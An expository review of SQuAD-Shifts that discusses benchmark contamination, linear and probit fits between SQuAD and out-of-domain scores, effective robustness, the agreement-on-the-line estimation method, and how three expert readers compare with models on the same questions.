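Similarity between models does not protect against overfitting if the test questions are in the training data, as they were for the three models trained on the development set. This is the greater danger for current language models, because their developers train them on huge collections of web text, which may include the public files of SQuAD's development set and SQuAD-Shifts. In the three-part split, the generalization gap is small only when the model is independent of the new test set, S′, and a leak of S′ breaks that independence.

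Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched about 35 terabytes of text for entries from 24 benchmarks. They cut each entry into overlapping 50-character strings and called it "dirty" in a collection if at least 80% of its strings appeared there. Of 1,000 SQuAD entries, 40.1% were dirty in DCLM-baseline, a filtered training collection, and 2.8% were dirty in the Pile, an older one. In two web crawls from early 2025, the shares were 2.7% and 33.0%, so exposure depends heavily on which pages a developer collects.

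For reading comprehension, Xu and colleagues searched only for the passages. SQuAD passages are Wikipedia paragraphs, which other websites may copy for reasons unrelated to SQuAD. The 40.1% is therefore not an estimate of how many questions and answers leaked. The search also misses passages with small edits.

Leaked answers help more than leaked passages. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), Jiang, Liu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch with and without SQuAD's development set in the training text. Average F1 was 9.07 without it, 9.78 with the passages added, and 11.45 with the questions and answers as well. Repeating the leaked text helped at first, but scores began to fall at around ten copies. These models had only 124 million parameters and scored about 9 on SQuAD without leaked data, so they are a poor guide to current systems.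 Larger models may be more sensitive to contamination. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that Kocyigit and colleagues found this in machine translation.

Developers often check for contamination by comparing scores on examples that appear clean with scores on those that appear leaked. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, did a version of this for GPT-3 and concluded that either they had overestimated contamination or it had little effect. Jiang and colleagues showed how such a check can mislead. They put every SQuAD question and answer into the training text, then applied a common word-overlap test. The model scored 9.92 on the questions labeled clean and 10.21 on those labeled dirty, a small difference that would have suggested no problem.

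More recent evidence on reading comprehension is thin. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, 2026) fine-tuned four open models on Arabic translations of test questions and then tested them in English. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, all four improved as exposure grew. On XQuAD, a multilingual extractive set, two improved, one fluctuated, and one collapsed at full exposure. Abbas and colleagues point out that XQuAD supplies the passage at test time, so having seen a question matters less than it does in a test of memory. Fine-tuning is only a stand-in for a leak during pretraining, and the collapse suggests fine-tuning can damage a model in other ways.

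Neither Xu and colleagues nor Abbas and colleagues examined SQuAD-Shifts. Test data leaking into training data could bias its results in either direction. If a model was trained on more of SQuAD than of SQuAD-Shifts, its drop on the new sets will look too large. If it was trained on the new sets as well, the drop may disappear even though the model reads no better. For a model trained after 2020, a score on New Wikipedia is no longer a reliable control. A new control would need questions written after the model's training data ends.

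## Fitting the line between SQuAD scores and scores on other text

A model's SQuAD score was a good predictor of its score on newspaper articles, posts and reviews, but each kind of text needed its own formula.

### One line for each kind of text

For each new test set, Miller and colleagues ran the archived models unchanged, plotted their new F1 scores against their official SQuAD scores, as for New Wikipedia, and fitted a straight line:

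$$\hat{y}=a+bx$$

Here x is a model's SQuAD score, ŷ is the line's predicted score on the new set, and b is the slope. R² is again the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for.

Each new score has a 95% confidence interval. For BERT-Large Baseline on Amazon, it runs from 80.2 to 81.5. The SQuAD scores have no intervals, because the leaderboard gives only an average over hidden questions. Some of the old programs did not run on some of the sets, so the results cover 107 SQuAD models on Amazon, 99 on New York Times and 91 on Reddit.

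| | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop in F1 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| Slope, F1 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 1.36 |
| R², F1 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Slope, F1 on the probit scale | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| R², F1 on the probit scale | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Mean drop in EM | 5.75 | 20.0 | 24.8 |
| Slope, EM | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| R², EM | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Progress on SQuAD carried over to the new test sets. Going by the slopes of the fitted lines, a model that scores 10 F1 points higher on SQuAD scores about 10 points higher on New York Times articles, 12 on Reddit posts and 14 on Amazon reviews.

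Each test set has its own line, and the lines differ mainly in height. BERT-Large scores 90.6 on New York Times but 81.2 on Reddit and 80.8 on Amazon, so using the New York Times line to predict its Amazon score would give an estimate about ten points too high. A SQuAD score doesn't indicate which line a new kind of text will follow. To find out, a developer has to collect questions and answers on that text and run several models on them.

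The mean drops also depend on which models are averaged. On Amazon, the BiDAF model from the AllenNLP library loses 21.0 points and XLNet-123 loses 9.2. The average drop of 17.4 points is typical of the models tested, most of which are older than BERT, but it would overstate the drop for a strong BERT model.

### The probit scale

A straight line can predict impossible scores, below 0 or above 100. On the Amazon test set, for example, the line through the scores of AllenNLP BiDAF and BERT-Large reaches zero at a SQuAD score of about 42 and is negative below that. Miller and colleagues therefore repeated each fit on the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100.

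The scale comes from the normal distribution. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The probit of a score F is the z for which this probability equals F/100, written Φ⁻¹(F/100). A score of 50 has a probit of 0, a score of 84.1 has a probit of 1, and a score of 97.7 has a probit of 2. Going from 50 to 51 adds 0.025 on this scale, while going from 95 to 96 adds 0.106, about four times as much. The line becomes

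$$\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\hat{y}}{100}\right)=a+b\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{x}{100}\right)$$

Drawn on ordinary axes, this line is a curve that stays between 0 and 100.

Switching to the probit scale raises R² from 0.89 to 0.94 on Amazon and from 0.91 to 0.94 on Reddit, but lowers it from 0.97 to 0.96 on New York Times. The switch helps most where the scores cover the widest range. On Amazon they run from 45.0 to 87.2, which is wide enough to show the bend in the curve. The two R² values for a test set are not strictly comparable, because each measures the share of variation explained on its own scale, so a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful. The improvement on Amazon is large enough to see in the plot.

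### A worked example on Amazon reviews

Two models are enough to draw a line and try it on others. AllenNLP BiDAF scores 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on Amazon, which are probits of 0.745 and 0.156. BERT-Large scores 92.7 and 80.8, or 1.454 and 0.871. The slope of the line through them is

$$b=\frac{0.871-0.156}{1.454-0.745}\approx 1.01$$

and the intercept is 0.156 − 1.01 × 0.745 ≈ −0.596.

XLNet-123 scores 94.9 on SQuAD, a probit of 1.635. The line gives 1.01 × 1.635 − 0.596 ≈ 1.055, which converts back to a predicted Amazon score of 85.4. The actual score is 85.7. A line through the same two models on the raw scale has a slope of 1.59 and predicts 84.3, which is 1.4 points too low. The table shows the same calculation for other leaderboard entries.

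| Model | SQuAD F1 | Raw prediction | Probit prediction | Amazon F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQA+IDR | 71.4 | 47.0 | 49.0 | 59.5 |
| Jenga (single model) | 82.8 | 65.1 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| BiDAF + Self Attention + ELMo | 85.9 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 69.2 |
| MARS (single model) | 89.5 | 75.7 | 74.9 | 68.6 |
| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 84.3 | 85.4 | 85.7 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 84.6 | 85.9 | 81.7 |

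For Jenga, BiDAF with ELMo, SpanBERT and XLNet-123, the probit prediction is within half a point of the actual score and always closer than the raw prediction. The raw line is too high between its two anchor models and too low above them, as expected if the true relation bends upward. But both predictions are off by several points for XLNet, MARS and RQA+IDR.

The line through two models differs from the one Miller and colleagues fitted through all the models, which has a probit slope of 0.95. Weak models that score unusually well on reviews, such as RQA+IDR, probably explain some of the difference, because they raise the low end of the fitted line and so flatten it.

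### Effective robustness and the XLNet outlier

Effective robustness is how far a model's score on a new set lies above what the line predicts from its SQuAD score. With F with subscript S for the SQuAD score, as before, and subscript S′ for the score on the new set, it is

$$\rho=F_{S'}-100\,\Phi\!\left(a+b\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{F_S}{100}\right)\right)$$

The subtraction separates two reasons a model might score higher on the Amazon reviews. The model may be better at question answering in general, which also raises its SQuAD score, or it may lose less than models with similar SQuAD scores when the text changes. Only the second counts as effective robustness. By the two-model line above, XLNet-123 has an effective robustness of 0.3 points, so its good Amazon score is almost exactly what the line predicts from its SQuAD score.

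A model with high effective robustness can still score well below other models on new text. RQA+IDR has an effective robustness of 10.5 points, but its Amazon score is 21 points below BERT-Large's. Effective robustness also depends on the fitted line, so values from two studies are comparable only if the studies used the same scale and similar reference models. For example, XLNet's effective robustness on Amazon is −4.2 with a line fitted to probit-transformed scores and −2.9 with a line fitted to raw scores.

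XLNet had the top score on SQuAD and on New Wikipedia, but it underperformed on Amazon and did so far more severely on New York Times. A probit line through BiDAF and BERT-Large predicts an F1 of 93.4 on New York Times, but XLNet scored 84.4. Its exact match (EM) score fell from 89.9 on SQuAD to 50.9, and its rank fell from first to 102nd. XLNet-123, a variant with nearly the same SQuAD score, reached 92.8 F1 and 86.0 EM on the same New York Times questions.

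Miller and colleagues suspected that unusual characters caused the drop in scores, because text from a newspaper's website can contain curly quotation marks and long dashes that a program may handle badly. They converted the Unicode characters to a standard form and replaced the punctuation with plain keyboard equivalents, but the large drop remained.

An exact match earns full F1 credit, so the average F1 of XLNet's other answers can be calculated from its exact-match and F1 scores. These answers averaged about 51 F1 on SQuAD and about 68 on New York Times, even though there were almost five times as many of them on New York Times. In most of the additional misses, XLNet must therefore have found the right part of the passage but started or ended the answer on the wrong word. That looks more like a fault in how this particular submission marks the edges of an answer than a failure to understand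 newspaper articles. Such a fault would also explain why XLNet-123 was not affected.

A developer who picked the top SQuAD model to extract exact answers from newspaper articles would have ended up with one of the worst models in the collection for that task. Whatever the cause, nobody could have predicted this from the leaderboard or from a new sample of Wikipedia questions.

### How much the straight lines prove

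R² depends heavily on the range of models, so an R² of 0.97 does not mean that a model's SQuAD score almost fully determines its score on other text. The SQuAD scores here run from 54.7 to 95.1. Over a range of 40 points, almost any sensible measure of quality will put the worst systems below the best, and errors of a few points barely lower R².

R² for the published New York Times scores depends on the range of SQuAD scores included. It is about 0.68 among the 27 models that score between 85 and 90 on SQuAD. Among the 23 that score above 90, it is only 0.16, but it rises to 0.71 without XLNet. People usually choose among the best few models, where the SQuAD ranking is a much weaker guide than the full plot suggests.

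Models with the same SQuAD score can differ a lot on Amazon reviews. The ensembles Conductor-net and aviqa-v2 both score 85.5 on SQuAD, but one scores 62.3 on reviews and the other 70.3. The confidence intervals are less than a point either way, so sampling error can't explain the eight-point gap. The line can reliably predict, for example, that BERT models will beat BiDAF models on reviews, but not which of two models a point apart on SQuAD will do better.

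Many of the 107 models are also related to each other. Seventeen have BERT in their names and 11 have BiDAF. Two InfoWord entries have identical scores on all three shifted sets and look like the same model submitted twice. Related models tend to fall near each other on the plot, which makes the trend look better supported than it is. A system built quite differently may not follow the same line, and Miller and colleagues found that some models trained on other data did not.

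A raw slope of 1.36 on Amazon means that the gap between SQuAD and Amazon scores shrinks by about a third of a point for every point gained on SQuAD. The raw slopes alone don't show that the problem is going away, because whether better models are less affected by the change of text depends on how one measures the effect.

| Model | F1 points lost on Amazon | Shortfall from 100 on Amazon, divided by shortfall on SQuAD | Difference in probits |
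|---|---|---|---|
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 21.0 | 1.9 | 0.59 |
| BiDAF + Self Attention + ELMo | 16.7 | 2.2 | 0.57 |
| BERT-Large Baseline | 11.9 | 2.6 | 0.58 |
| XLNet-123 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 0.57 |

XLNet-123 loses less than half as many points as BiDAF on reviews. But moving to reviews nearly doubles BiDAF's shortfall and almost triples XLNet-123's, so by that measure the better model deteriorates more. On the probit scale, all four models drop by about the same amount. For a user who cares about the number of bad answers, the smaller loss in points is better, and the other columns are no reason to prefer BiDAF. They are, however, evidence against the claim that progress on SQuAD has made models more robust.

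The probit scale can't settle the matter, because there is no strong reason to think it is the correct scale for F1. It suits a success rate, such as the share of questions answered correctly, but F1 averages partial credit, and quite different mixtures of perfect, partial and wrong answers can produce the same F1. A line on the probit scale also has to pair a perfect SQuAD score with a perfect Amazon score, while the raw line through BiDAF and BERT-Large predicts about 92 on Amazon for a model that scores 100 on SQuAD. No model scored close enough to 100 to show which is right. The probit scale is best seen as a convenience that makes the points lie straighter. People score well above the lines on either scale, so the lines are not a limit set by the questions.

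### Why such lines might arise

A simple model shows how a straight line on the probit scale could come about. Suppose every question has a difficulty and every system has a skill θ, and a system answers correctly whenever its skill exceeds the difficulty. If the difficulties in SQuAD follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, a system gets a share p = Φ((θ − m)/s) of the questions right. Reviews have their own mean m′ and standard deviation s′, and the system gets a share p′ right. Eliminating θ from the two equations gives

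$$\Phi^{-1}(p')=\frac{s}{s'}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{m-m'}{s'}$$

A straight line relates SQuAD scores to scores on another test set, with the same slope and intercept for every system. The line is lower if the other test set's questions are harder, and flatter if their difficulty varies more. A slope of 0.95 on the Amazon test set would mean that difficulty varies about 5% more there than on SQuAD.

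The derivation requires two strong assumptions. Each system must have the same skill on both kinds of text, and a stronger system must correctly answer every question that a weaker one does. XLNet's result on the New York Times test set violates both assumptions.

Published theory uses weaker versions of such assumptions. According to a brief review in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra analyzed the lines by assuming that a weaker model is unlikely to be right on an example that a stronger model gets wrong. John Miller later led a study of image models with other coauthors. They assumed normally distributed data instead, and predicted a line when the variables in the two datasets vary together in the same pattern, apart from an overall scaling. In an experiment with noisy images, noise that matched the pattern in the original images produced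 a straighter line than noise that did not.

It is unclear how much of this applies to reading comprehension. EM follows the lines less closely than F1 does on all three shifted sets, with a probit R² between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 for F1. One might expect the opposite, because the theories concern classifiers, which are either right or wrong on each example, and EM fits that description better than F1 does. The result is only mild evidence against the theories, since XLNet's collapse must account for part of the scatter on New York Times.

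### Estimating a new score without reference answers

Fitting the line requires reference answers for the new text, which take a lot of work to collect. At the recommended pace for SQuAD-Shifts, each paragraph with five questions took about 14 minutes of crowdworkers' time. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line from questions alone.

Their method uses the agreement between two models. This is how often they give the same answer, whether or not it is correct. For question answering, they treat one model's answers as the reference answers, compute the other model's F1 against them, then swap the roles and average the two results. They ran 99 of the SQuAD models on the Amazon questions and plotted each pair's agreement on Amazon against its agreement on SQuAD. The points lay close to a line, with an R² of 0.94, and this line was close to the one for the models' scores.

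The match between accuracy and agreement is surprising, because two models can agree on a wrong answer. Baek and colleagues also saw it in image classification. On ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the probit slope was 0.95 for accuracy and 0.97 for agreement. On Camelyon17, a set of cancer tissue images, neither accuracy (R² = 0.26) nor agreement (R² = 0.23) followed a clear line. If the match holds in general, developers can use agreement to check whether scores on the old test set are a useful guide to scores on new data, even if they have no reference answers for the new data. Baek and colleagues observed the match in the networks and datasets they tried, but they have not proved that it holds in general.

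The simpler version of their estimate, ALine-S, fits a line to the agreements and applies it to the scores. Suppose that pairs of models with an agreement of 80 on SQuAD have an agreement of 60 on reviews, and that pairs with 90 on SQuAD have 75 on reviews. The probits are 0.842 and 0.253 for the first group and 1.282 and 0.674 for the second, so the slope is about 0.96 and the intercept about −0.55. A model that scores 92.7 on SQuAD therefore has an estimated score of about 80 on reviews, and calculating it requires no reference answers for the reviews.

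ALine-D also uses how much each particular model agrees with the others on the new text. Write z for the probit, F and F′ for a model's scores on the old and new text, and A and A′ for a pair's agreement on each. If scores and agreements follow the same line, averaging the equations for models i and j and subtracting the one for their agreement removes the intercept:

$$\frac{z(F'_i)+z(F'_j)}{2}=z(A'_{ij})+b\left(\frac{z(F_i)+z(F_j)}{2}-z(A_{ij})\right)$$

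Everything on the right side of the equation can be computed without answers for the new text. Each pair of models gives one equation, so 99 models give 4,851 equations for 99 unknown scores, and least squares finds the scores that fit them best. The method requires at least three models. On Amazon, the ALine-D estimates were off by 2.8 F1 points on average, which is small compared with the average drop of 17.4 points.

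### Tests on later language models

The 99 leaderboard models came from many teams and differed in design. A developer today is more likely to have several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, and these may be too similar for the method to work. Mehra and colleagues examined this in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) by fine-tuning models on SQuAD and testing them on SQuAD-Shifts.

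One experiment used fine-tuned copies of GPT2-Medium, an early OpenAI language model, and varied one part of the training at a time. Some copies started with different random numbers in the final layer, which picks the start and end of the answer. Others were trained on the questions in a different order, or on a different random tenth of them. On Amazon, the ALine-D estimates were off by 6.3% of the true score with random final layers, 10.3% with different orders and 16.2% with different questions. In the last two cases, the copies' answers still agreed with each other on the new text even as their scores fell, so the agreement line was too close to the diagonal and the estimates were too high. Random final layers did not always give accurate estimates, since copies of BERT made this way had an error of 14.7% on Amazon.

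Mixing different pretrained models worked better. Mehra and colleagues combined fine-tuned models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, with up to 7 billion parameters, and found that they all fell on the same line for each test set. They then compared ALine with methods that rely on a model's confidence in its answers. Average threshold confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that, on familiar text, the share of answers above it equals the share that are correct. The share of answers above that threshold on the new text is then the estimated score. DOC-Feat subtracts the drop in average confidence from the score on familiar text. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score.

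| Test set | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | DOC-Feat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Reddit | 3.6 | 3.5 | 19.1 | 9.2 |
| Amazon | 3.6 | 4.9 | 24.4 | 7.3 |
| New Wikipedia | 6.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 7.5 |

ALine does best on the three sets from outside Wikipedia, and its advantage is largest on Reddit and Amazon, where an estimate is most useful. The comparison is not quite even, because the confidence methods have no version for F1 and had to estimate exact match (EM) instead. EM is lower than F1, so an error of the same number of points is a larger percentage of EM, which favors ALine. However, Mehra and colleagues gave the confidence methods an advantage by running each one with and without an adjustment to the confidences and reporting the smaller error.

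On New Wikipedia, ATC beat both versions of ALine, even though estimating EM put it at a disadvantage. Oddly, ALine does worst on the set closest to SQuAD. For a model that scores 80, an error of 6.3% is five points, while the leaderboard models scored only 1.5 points lower on New Wikipedia than on SQuAD. For models like those, assuming that the score stays the same would have been more accurate. ALine is worth using when there is reason to expect a large drop, but much less so for new samples of familiar text.

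The method also works for models that write their answers instead of selecting a span. Mehra and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT2 to do this, and the ALine-S estimates were off by 1.3 to 3.5 F1 points across the four sets, whichever way they varied the copies. The error was largest on Amazon reviews, where it averaged almost 14% of the true score, which implies that many of the copies scored poorly there.

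The linear relationship seems to require fine-tuning. When Mehra and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B (versions saved at different points in pretraining) without fine-tuning on SQuAD, SQuAD scores were only weakly related to scores on the new text. Agreement did not follow a strong line either, so ALine could not give reliable estimates. People now mostly use language models in a similar way, zero-shot or with a few examples in the prompt. Checkpoints of one 7-billion-parameter model are not representative of today's leading systems, but the result is a good reason to check the lines from 2020 on some questions with known answers before applying them to a current model.

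## How well people do on the same questions

A model that scores 81 on questions about Amazon reviews may be bad at reading reviews, or the questions may be too muddled for anyone to match the crowdworkers' answers. We can't tell which from the models' scores alone, because muddled questions would lower every model's score. Miller and colleagues therefore had three people answer questions from every set. They scored about 92 on both Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, while the best models from the SQuAD leaderboard scored 85 on Reddit and 87 on Amazon.

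### Crowdworkers and practiced readers

Rajpurkar and colleagues had already calculated a human score for SQuAD from the dataset itself. They treated the second crowdworker answer to each question as the human prediction and scored it against the other answers. On the version 1.0 test set, this gave an F1 of 86.8 and an exact match of 77.0. The leaderboard's human F1 of 91.2 is for version 1.1.

This method puts people at a disadvantage. When a question has three answers, a model can match any of them, but a person can match only two, because the third is their own. If one worker marks a longer span than the other two, a model that returns the longer span gets full marks, but the worker who marked it does not. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a critique of human baselines in natural language understanding, conclude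 that SQuAD's human score is probably too low for this reason. They also suspect that pay of $9 an hour did not motivate the workers to do their best.

The workers also had no way to learn what a typical SQuAD answer looks like, because nobody told them how much detail to include or whether their earlier answers had matched. Most of their mismatches involved extra words rather than wrong facts, and the scores by answer type fit this. On the development set, crowdworkers scored 95.4 when the answer was a person's name and 93.9 when it was a date, but 84.5 for clauses and 82.4 for verb phrases. A name has much clearer boundaries than a verb phrase. The old human score therefore largely measures how well people agree on where an answer begins and ends.

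Miller and colleagues wanted human readers who, like the models, had learned SQuAD's conventions. Three members of the team, all graduate students or postdocs, first answered 500 practice questions from SQuAD's training set and compared their answers with the reference answers. Each then answered about 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set, because the test set is hidden, and about 1,000 from each of the new sets, using the same interface and procedure as the crowdworkers. They practiced on far fewer questions than the 87,599 a model trains on. All of their practice questions were about Wikipedia text, so they had no more practice than the models at answering SQuAD-style questions about posts and reviews.

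### The scores

The table gives each reader's F1 with its 95% confidence interval.

| Test set | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD development set | 94.9 (93.8–96.0) | 94.9 (93.8–96.0) | 95.6 (94.5–96.6) | 95.1 |
| New Wikipedia | 92.5 (91.1–93.8) | 92.4 (91.0–93.8) | 92.3 (90.8–93.8) | 92.4 |
| New York Times | 95.0 (93.9–96.1) | 96.3 (95.4–97.1) | 93.7 (92.4–95.0) | 95.0 |
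| Reddit | 92.4 (91.1–93.7) | 92.6 (91.3–93.9) | 91.7 (90.2–93.2) | 92.2 |
| Amazon | 92.6 (91.3–93.9) | 92.4 (91.1–93.7) | 91.2 (89.6–92.8) | 92.1 |

The three readers are close to one another everywhere except on New York Times articles, where 2.6 points separate the best from the worst.

The practiced readers average 95.1 F1 on SQuAD, about four points above the official human score on the leaderboard. BERT was still more than three points below these readers when it passed the official score, and XLNet only drew level with them. Declerck and colleagues report that the best systems led the official human score on SQuAD by 8.3 exact-match points. XLNet's exact match is 89.9 and the practiced readers average 89.4, so most of that lead came from the official score being low.

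### People lose points on new Wikipedia questions too

The readers scored 0.1 points lower on the New York Times set than on SQuAD, 2.7 lower on New Wikipedia, 2.9 lower on Reddit and 3.0 lower on Amazon. New Wikipedia has the same source as SQuAD, so the Amazon drop can't simply be attributed to the move from an encyclopedia to product reviews.

All three readers lost at least 2.4 points on the new questions, and sampling error alone would rarely produce an average loss that large. Something about the new questions or their reference answers must lower a careful reader's score by two or three points. Noisier reference answers would have this effect. SQuAD's development set may also be unusually easy for people. In version 1.0, crowdworkers scored 90.5 on it and 86.8 on the test set, while Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression scored 51.0 on both. The official test score for people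 rose to 91.2 in version 1.1, so that difference may since have disappeared. Still, the version 1.0 scores suggest that two samples from one procedure can be equally hard for a program but not for people.

The top models have little room left to improve on New Wikipedia, where XLNet and SpanBERT both score 92.3, level with the human readers. A system could still score higher by learning the crowdworkers' habits better than the readers did, but any further gains would probably come more from those habits than from better reading.

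New Wikipedia shares its collection process with the other new sets, so it is a fairer baseline than SQuAD for measuring how much F1 drops when the text changes. The table shows the change in F1 from New Wikipedia to each of the others.

| | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | +2.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| XLNet-123 | +0.6 | −7.3 | −6.5 |
| BERT-Large Baseline | −0.2 | −9.6 | −10.0 |
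| AllenNLP BiDAF | −2.7 | −16.9 | −20.3 |

People's scores barely drop on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Their exact-match scores do fall a little, by 3.1 points on Reddit and 3.6 on Amazon, while BERT-Large's fall by 12.9 and 15.2.

People's gain of 2.6 points on newspaper articles is hard to explain. If the new collection process were simply noisier than the old one, people should have lost points there too. Newspaper text may produce clearer questions, or the 48 articles in New Wikipedia may happen to be difficult. If those articles are difficult, New Wikipedia is too low a baseline and understates how much people lose on the other sets. Measured from the New York Times set, the baseline least favorable to people, they lose 2.8 points on Reddit and 2.9 on Amazon, less than a third of BERT-Large's losses of 9.4 and 9.8.

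### Can harder or noisier questions explain the drop?

If a question is ambiguous or its reference answers are wrong, even a perfect reader will sometimes lose points. Statisticians call the lowest error any method could achieve on a kind of data the Bayes error, or irreducible error. Amazon reviews might have a much higher irreducible error than Wikipedia articles, in which case the models' low scores would reflect the data rather than a weakness in the models.

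People average 92.1 on the Amazon test set, so at most 7.9 points of a model's shortfall from a perfect score are unavoidable. BERT-Large falls 19.2 points short, so at least 11.3 of those points are avoidable.

By a rough calculation, bad reference answers could account for about three of the 11.9 points BERT-Large lost from SQuAD to Amazon. The calculation assumes that bad reference answers caused the whole human drop, from 95.1 to 92.1, and that they lowered human and model scores by the same proportion, about 3%. BERT-Large would then have fallen from 92.7 to about 90, but it fell to 80.8.

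People scored 95.1 on SQuAD and 92.1 on Amazon. The probit line through BiDAF and BERT-Large predicts an Amazon score of 85.9 for a model with the same SQuAD score. The same calculation for the other test sets gives the following results.

| Test set | Predicted F1 at a SQuAD score of 95.1 | People's F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 93.3 | 92.4 | −0.9 |
| New York Times | 93.4 | 95.0 | +1.6 |
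| Reddit | 85.7 | 92.2 | +6.5 |
| Amazon | 85.9 | 92.1 | +6.2 |

On New Wikipedia, people do about as well as a model with their SQuAD score would. They score higher than such a model would only when the text comes from a different source, by a little on newspaper articles and by more than six points on both Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The prediction for Amazon is supported by an actual model's result as well as the fitted line, because XLNet-123, with nearly the same SQuAD score as the human readers, scored 85.7 on Amazon.

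If questions about reviews were harder for every reader in the same way, human scores would have fallen on the same line as the models' scores. Miller and colleagues conclude that a change in irreducible error can't explain the whole drop, and this seems right. The conclusion is narrow, though, because the questions may well be harder for models in ways that don't affect people, and the human scores don't show what those ways are.

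The new text was probably also more familiar to the three readers than to BERT. They had practiced the task only on Wikipedia, but they had presumably been reading online posts and reviews for years, whereas BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Some of the readers' apparent robustness may therefore come from wider reading, which weakens any claim that people generalize better from the same experience. The argument about irreducible error is unaffected, because it requires only that somebody can answer the questions.

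### Objections to the human scores

Three researchers are a poor sample of people in general. These three read for a living, knew what the study was about, and had helped choose the texts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 framework for comparing AI systems with people, calls for a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, so the three would not qualify as a baseline.

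One good reader is enough to show that the questions are answerable, and choosing skilled readers helps with that. But the three readers' scores can't support a statement such as "the average person scores 92 on Amazon reviews", and testing whether a model reads reviews as well as its users do would need a broader sample. The scores also don't show whether ordinary readers' scores would stay as steady when the text changes. Scoring the crowdworkers' answers on all four new sets by SQuAD's original method would be an easy way to find out.

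A more serious concern is that the readers knew the hypothesis. They might have tried harder on reviews than on Wikipedia without meaning to. They may also have seen some of the questions when the team inspected New Wikipedia and Amazon for faults, and if that inspection came first, they could have remembered answers. However, the inspection did not cover Reddit, where people score as well as on Amazon. Trying less hard on SQuAD could not have created the gap. For the two-model line to predict an Amazon score of 92.1, the readers' SQuAD score would have to be 97.7, but the upper ends of their confidence intervals are 96.0, 96.0 and 96.6.

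Another problem is that people and models did not answer the same questions. Declerck and colleagues find this to be the most glaring flaw in SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks. On one of its tasks, the human score is based on 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, while systems answer the whole set. Miller and colleagues' readers answered a larger share, roughly a tenth of each new set, but their score would still be too high if those questions were unusually easy.

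The confidence intervals, about 1.4 points either way on New Wikipedia and Amazon, show how large this effect could be. If all three readers answered the same questions, averaging their scores would hardly narrow the intervals, and the difference between the two sets could be off by about two points. People's real loss on Amazon might then be a little over two points instead of 0.3, compared with 10.0 for BERT-Large. Scoring the models on exactly the questions that the people answered would have been better and required no extra human work.

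On SQuAD, the people's scores also come from the development set, while the models' come from the test set, so people and XLNet may not really be level at 95.1. This mismatch matters less for the comparison with the line, because a lower human score on the test set would lower the predicted score on Amazon and widen the gap in people's favor.

The metric is probably not the source of the human advantage. F1 penalizes correct answers of a different length, so the human score of 92.1 on Amazon doesn't mean that people misread 8% of the reviews. The F1 and exact-match scores imply that people's inexact answers still averaged about 60 F1 there, compared with about 43 for BERT-Large. People's inexact answers are more often in the right place than the model's, with a few words too many or too few. F1 therefore probably understates people's accuracy by more than the model's.

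A subtler version of this objection is that a person may be good at guessing which of several acceptable spans another person would mark, and so score higher without understanding the review any better than a model. Models can learn which spans people tend to mark from thousands of Wikipedia examples, but they have no such examples for reviews. This could account for part of the gap, and F1 doesn't separate it from a difference in comprehension. Human judges could separate the two by marking whether each answer is acceptable, and Declerck and colleagues recommend adding such judgments to automatic scores.

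### Later guidance, and current models

Human baselines have long been criticized, and the criticism has become more systematic. In *Position* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 113 human baselines used in model evaluations and found that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "super-human" performance. They also offer a checklist for reporting such studies. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, developers should state how many people took part, how they were recruited, and how the human test differed from the one the model took.

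Miller and colleagues' human baseline predates these standards but meets them fairly well. They report how many readers took part, how the readers trained and what each one scored, with intervals. The readers used the same interface as the crowdworkers. The baseline's weaknesses are the small number of readers, their stake in the result and the unequal samples of questions. Declerck and colleagues caution that without better experiments, nobody can claim either that models have overtaken people or that people are still ahead. For SQuAD models on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews in 2020, there is good evidence that people were ahead. Their lead is several times larger than the sampling error, and it appears for each reader separately.

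It is unclear whether anyone has compared a current model with people on SQuAD-Shifts. Checking whether a new model beats the three readers' 92.1 would give weak evidence either way, because the model may have seen the answers in training, and it would lose F1 for putting a correct answer in a full sentence.

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on the distinction between performance, the score on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. Differences in how people and machines receive a task can make the score a poor measure of ability. Early results for ChatGPT may be an example. Declerck and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that it did 20% worse than the best systems on SQuAD 2.0. Those systems had trained on thousands of SQuAD answers, while ChatGPT was used zero-shot, with no examples of the form of answer that would score well.

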